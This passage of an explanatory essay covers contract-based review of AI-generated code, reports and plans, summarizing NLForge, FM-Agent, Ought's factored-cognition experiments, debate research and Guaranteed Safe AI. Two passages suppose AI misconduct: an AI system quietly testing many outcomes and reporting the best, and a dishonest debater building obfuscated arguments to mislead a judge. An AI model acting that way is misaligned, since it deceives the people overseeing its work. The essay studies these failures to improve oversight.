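| None | Proofs added to finished programs | 3 minutes |
| 1 point | PACT, smallest fall on HumanEval+ | About 5 minutes |
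| 5 points | PACT, largest fall on HumanEval+ | 15 minutes |
| 14 points | Dafny programs with postconditions, HumanEval | About 37 minutes |
| 91 points | VeriContest, GPT-5.5 doing all three tasks | About 3 hours 40 minutes |

These savings can come after the first review, since contracts help most when code changes later. If contracts save 5 minutes per later review, a change needs three such reviews to save 15 minutes.

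If the system may fall back on plain code when it can't produce a version with contracts, no changes are lost and the only cost is $5 per attempt. If a successful attempt saves 15 minutes of review, contracts break even when one attempt in five succeeds. With the same saving, a strict requirement to use contracts is worthwhile only if it loses no more than 5% of the changes. A strict requirement makes more sense where unverified code is unacceptable anyway, since a failed proof is then a reason not to use the program.

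The formula also leaves out the time spent fixing faults that reach users. Suppose contracts prevent one more of these faults in every 100 changes, and each takes 40 hours to fix. That saves an average of 24 minutes per change, enough to offset a 5-point loss even if review becomes no faster. But if convincing contracts lead reviewers to miss one more fault per 100 changes, they add 24 minutes per change instead.

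## Whether contracts can be written for work other than code and proofs

The verifiers described so far check code or mathematics. AI systems also write research reports, experimental designs, plans and legal analyses, and no verifier exists for these. People can still divide such work into parts and state what each part assumes and delivers. But these contracts are in ordinary language, so two readers may understand them differently, and a person or an AI model has to judge whether each part meets its contract.

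### A report in three parts

Suppose an AI system reports on whether text reminders reduce missed appointments at a group of clinics. The figures here are invented.

```
data
  relies on   the booking system recording attendance correctly
  delivers    a table with one row per appointment, 1,000 with a
              reminder and 1,000 without; a computer chose at random
              which patients got reminders
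  leaves out  no appointments in the trial

analysis
  relies on   random choice of who got a reminder;
              each row being a different patient
  delivers    missed appointments fell from 20% to 15%, and the
              95% confidence interval for the fall is 2 to 8 points
  leaves out  no rows of the table

recommendation
  relies on   the result of the analysis;
              next year's patients resembling those in the trial
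  delivers    reminders for next year's 100,000 appointments
              would prevent about 5,000 missed ones
```

A reviewer can find a fault here just by comparing the first two contracts. The analysis assumes that each row is a different patient, but the data part guarantees only one row per appointment. Suppose every patient had four appointments and either kept them all or missed them all. The 1,000 rows in each group then carry only as much information as 250 patients, which doubles the margin of error. The interval widens to about -2 to 12 points, so the reminders may have had no effect.

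Other questions about the report are harder to check part by part:

| Question | Can a reviewer answer it locally? |
|---|---|
| Do the percentages follow from the table? | Yes, from the analysis and the table |
| Does the data part guarantee what the analysis assumes? | Yes, from the two contracts |
| Does the recommendation go beyond the result? | Yes, from the two contracts |
| Did the booking system record attendance correctly? | No, somebody has to investigate the clinics |
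| Will next year's patients be similar? | No, this takes knowledge from outside the report |
| Did the AI system try other outcomes and report the best one? | No, this depends on the history of the whole project |

The contracts state the assumptions about the booking system and next year's patients, so a reviewer knows what to investigate, but they don't mention any other outcomes the AI system may have tested. If the system tested 20 independent outcomes that reminders don't affect, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level is about 64%. Every statement in the report could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. A clause stating that nobody tested other outcomes would help only if the reviewer could check it against a complete log of the work. As with the earlier leak of a secret, the problem depends on what else could have happened, which here means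 the other reports the system might have written.

The difficulty with plans is different because their steps share staff and money. Each step can state what it needs, but somebody has to add up the totals and check whether two steps need the same person in the same week.

### Contracts in ordinary language

Researchers have mostly tested informal contracts on code, where they can compare an AI model's judgment with a known answer. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, describe NLForge, which uses a language model, without a formal verifier, to look for memory errors and similar faults in C programs. It starts with the functions that call no others. For each one, the model summarizes what memory the function reserves or releases and what its callers must ensure, for example that "p must not have been previously freed". When the model analyses a caller,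 it sees these summaries instead of the called functions' code.

Li and Song compared this method with giving the same model the whole program at once. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the whole program and the second is for summaries.

| Tests | Model | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet (short artificial programs) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 897, 897 | 153, 96 |
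| Juliet | Qwen3.5 | 853, 866 | 63, 137 |
| Juliet | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 893, 872 | 307, 183 |
| Data structures | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 235, 243 | 110, 206 |
| Data structures | Qwen3.5 | 119, 192 | 42, 139 |
| Data structures | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 223, 184 | 176, 177 |
| Control flow (includes real software) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79, 82 | 4, 5 |
| Control flow | Qwen3.5 | 41, 77 | 1, 1 |
| Control flow | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50, 63 | 7, 4 |

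On the Juliet tests, summaries cut Sonnet's false alarms by more than a third without losing any detections, but they more than doubled Qwen's. On data structures, summaries nearly doubled Sonnet's false alarms. Across all tests and models, summaries found 86 more faults and raised 85 more false alarms. Li and Song reported these figures while the Juliet experiments were still running, so the figures may change.

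The results on the control-flow tests are the most encouraging, because all three models found more faults there and total false alarms fell slightly, from 12 to 10. The programs in these tests are more complex than the others, and local review should help most with complex programs. But there were only about 107 of these tests.

Informal checking also remains much less reliable than a formal tool. On a slightly larger set of 2,786 tests, NLForge with Sonnet answered every one and was wrong on 358. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no mistakes but left 247 undecided.

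Like Infer, NLForge derives its summaries from the code, bugs included. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, try to avoid this by working from the callers down:

1. A language model writes a contract for the program's entry point, using the code and documents such as a language standard. It also writes down what the entry point needs from each function it calls.
2. The model repeats this for the functions below. If a function has several callers, its precondition has to allow whatever any of them supplies, and its postcondition has to deliver what all of them need.
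3. The model works through each function in small blocks, stating in English what holds after each block, much like a series of Hoare triples. It then compares the result with the postcondition.
4. If they don't match, the model writes up to ten test cases for the whole program. The system reports a bug only if a test triggers it.

One bug was in a C compiler that Claude had written. A function that recognizes C keywords rejected any word that didn't start with one of 16 characters, so it missed the keyword `nullptr`. When Claude derived a contract from the function's code, the contract included this restriction. The contract derived from the function's callers required it to recognize every keyword, which exposed the bug.

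Ding and colleagues tested FM-Agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, on four systems that AI agents had written:

| System | Lines of code | Functions | New bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, the C compiler | 143,000 | 4,957 | 339 |
| VibeTensor, a machine-learning system | 108,000 | 3,031 | 141 |
| VibeOS, an operating system | 15,000 | 452 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP, a database | 11,000 | 109 | 19 |

The work took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens. The developers had already tested these systems, in one case with several AI reviewers, so finding 522 new bugs is impressive. A simpler version that took its contracts from the code and skipped the step-by-step reasoning found only 57 bugs in the compiler. Since it made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

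FM-Agent handles only sequential code, and Ding and colleagues don't claim that it finds every bug. It also relies heavily on its last step, in which it can compile a test program with both CCC and an established compiler and compare the results. A legal opinion can't be run in a similar way, so a reviewer of informal work would have to judge the model's suspected faults without this test.

### People who each see one part

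Ought, a research organization, studied whether people can do difficult mental work when each person sees only a small piece of it. It called this factored cognition and hoped to learn whether people could build and supervise AI systems the same way.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 programmers took turns at 40 mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left the code and notes for the next. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The programmers solved four puzzles in a total of 48 hours of work. The longest chain had 41 people, and a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

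One player later recalled sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task with a clear contract, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient. They hadn't rigorously compared it with people working alone, and 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer.

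In another set of experiments, participants answered reading-comprehension questions by splitting them into smaller questions for each other. Ought (2018) reported that this took at least one to two hours for questions that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

These experiments divided the writing of an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a switch to experiments that divide the checking, as local review does, and Ought (2020) reports the results of one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence.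 The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The experiment covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and two other reasonable rules were right 59% and 55% of the time.

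Ought concluded that judges who see one step can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was "brittle" because judges disagreed so much. One of the rules accepted nine false claims, and Ought found that in eight of these cases judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The supporting claims showed that the reviewer was glad the film had spread, but the reason was its artistic treatment of history. This resembles a contract for `abs` that is too weak for its caller, except that no verifier rejected the call.

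The same rule rejected 12 true claims. In half of them the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, for example when a whole paragraph suggested that a film was good but no single sentence did. Arguments with more steps might handle such cases, as Ought hoped, but every extra step is another chance for a mistake. If judges wrongly reject 5% of sound steps, a sound argument with four steps passes 81% of the time and one with 100 steps passes less than 1% of the time. Formal proofs can have millions of steps because a proof checker almost never makes such mistakes.

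In a comment on Evans's post about the 2020 experiment, the computer scientist Wei Dai said the results seemed inconclusive and asked what had happened to the research afterward.

### When nobody can find the wrong step

More skilled judges would not remove every difficulty, because even experts who know that an argument is wrong sometimes can't tell which step contains the error.

This problem arose in research on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges the result. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that one function returns the wrong value. They argue about smaller and smaller details until they disagree only about which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that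 up without reading the rest of the change. If debate worked perfectly, the judge would need to check only one small claim, however long the work was.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. Suppose N is a number with hundreds of digits. An honest debater can show with a standard test that N isn't prime, but neither side can find its factors. The dishonest debater argues that N is prime because of two claims:

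- no number from 2 up to X divides N
- no number above X, up to the square root of N, divides N

If N is the product of two different primes, exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't say which one. Anyone who could always tell could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the range.

Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge might see through this trick, because the two sides' arguments look so different. But in their tests with human debaters, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct what they call an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, and it would look like an honest one. The debater picks a plausible claim that has about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. After enough rounds, the argument probably contains a false claim, but even the debater may not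 know which one is false.

For example, if an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. A correct argument of the same length passes all 50 checks, but the wrong one also passes 95% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence that an argument is correct. The debaters' estimates don't help either. If both agree that each step is 99.9% likely to be right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only 37%, and a dishonest debater can raise the same doubt about a correct argument.

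Random checks do work if a wrong argument would have many flaws. If 100 of 1,000 steps are flawed, checking 50 at random would catch a flawed step more than 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

Informal work has no equivalent of Lean to reject a false lemma, so a plausible false claim can go undetected, and every part that relies on it will pass local review. Requiring AI systems to spell out every step may also lose some of what they know, as with the legibility tax. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a claim even if the expert can't write an argument for it that a layperson can check.

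### Making the author find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change who has to find the mistake in a debate. In their version, the prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then has to choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

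In the example with N, Bob can assign a probability of 50% to each of Alice's two claims. One of these estimates is too low, but Alice doesn't know which, so on average she gains nothing by challenging either. But if Alice is honest and Bob assigns 50% to a lemma she can prove, she can gain by challenging his estimate and defending the lemma in the next round.

Bob can still defeat some correct arguments. Suppose Alice's argument needs all 1,000 of its steps, and Bob rates each as 99.9% likely. Each estimate is so close to the truth that she has little to gain by challenging it, but together they imply that her conclusion is probably false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change that of the main one.

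The next table compares two arguments with ten independent claims each. One holds only if all ten are true, while the other has enough overlapping evidence that it holds if any eight are true.

| Probability of each claim | Conclusion needs all ten | Conclusion needs any eight |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | About 99% |

The second argument is much more stable. In code review, Alice might achieve this stability with overlapping tests, so that the case for her code doesn't depend on any single test.

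The theorem shows that Alice can win against any Bob if a stable argument exists and she can defend its parts. An honest Bob who uses comparable computing effort can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. Unstable arguments therefore make the method less useful but not less safe, because they lead it to reject some correct work rather than accept wrong work. A July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem. It defines stability using the overall probability of each smaller claim, instead of the conditional probabilities used in the original.

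Stability, like the requirement that each module depend on only a few others, limits how far a problem in one part can spread. But having few dependencies isn't enough. In a chain of 1,000 claims where each relies only on the one before it, a single false claim leaves every later claim unsupported. This structure can work for code if a verifier checks every step. Informal work probably also needs some redundancy, such as a second data source for the clinic report or an independent analysis.

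The result is theoretical and doesn't show how often real research questions or plans have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the stability requirement natural, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. That is reasonable, but it means some correct expert work will fail this kind of review.

### Formal guarantees about the world

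Another approach is to describe more of the world mathematically, so that a verifier can check what an AI system does in it. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification in that model. They want developers to be required to demonstrate such guarantees above some level of risk or capability.

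In effect, this is an assume-guarantee contract for behavior. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam:

```
gate controller
  relies on   no more than 500 cubic meters of water entering per second;
              the gates opening fully within 10 minutes, and then
              releasing up to 600 cubic meters per second
  guarantees  the water never rises above 40 meters
```

If the reservoir covers one square kilometer, at most 300,000 cubic meters can enter while the gates are opening, which raises the water by 0.3 meters. A controller that always starts opening the gates before the water reaches 39.7 meters, and keeps them open until the water falls, therefore meets its guarantee. But if a storm brings in 700 cubic meters per second, the water keeps rising by 0.36 meters an hour even with the gates fully open. The proof is still valid, but its model of the world was wrong about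 the inflow, just as the assumption about Ariane 5's horizontal speed was wrong.

Critics object that this problem gets much worse outside engineering. A model for an AI system that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts would have to describe how people react, and its specification would have to define harm. A verifier can't prove that either is right, and people often misread even short specifications. Supporters can reply that a model may be deliberately cautious, for example by allowing for floods larger than any on record, and that the system can switch to a safe fallback when measurements contradict the model. This reply is convincing for dams and software, where engineers know what to measure and what a safe fallback is. It is much weaker for the clinic report, because a verifier could prove that the software calculated the percentages correctly, but somebody would still have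 to judge whether next year's patients will be like this year's.

According to the proposal, such guarantees are plausibly feasible, and the resulting systems could remain competitive with AI systems that lack them. Recent progress in AI-written proofs makes the verification part of that claim more believable than it was in 2024, but does much less to support the part about the world model. ARIA, a British government research agency, now concentrates its Safeguarded AI program on formal methods that AI makes possible. One part of the program funds speculative, long-term work on theory and tools, and the other funds teams to apply current methods to important practical problems.
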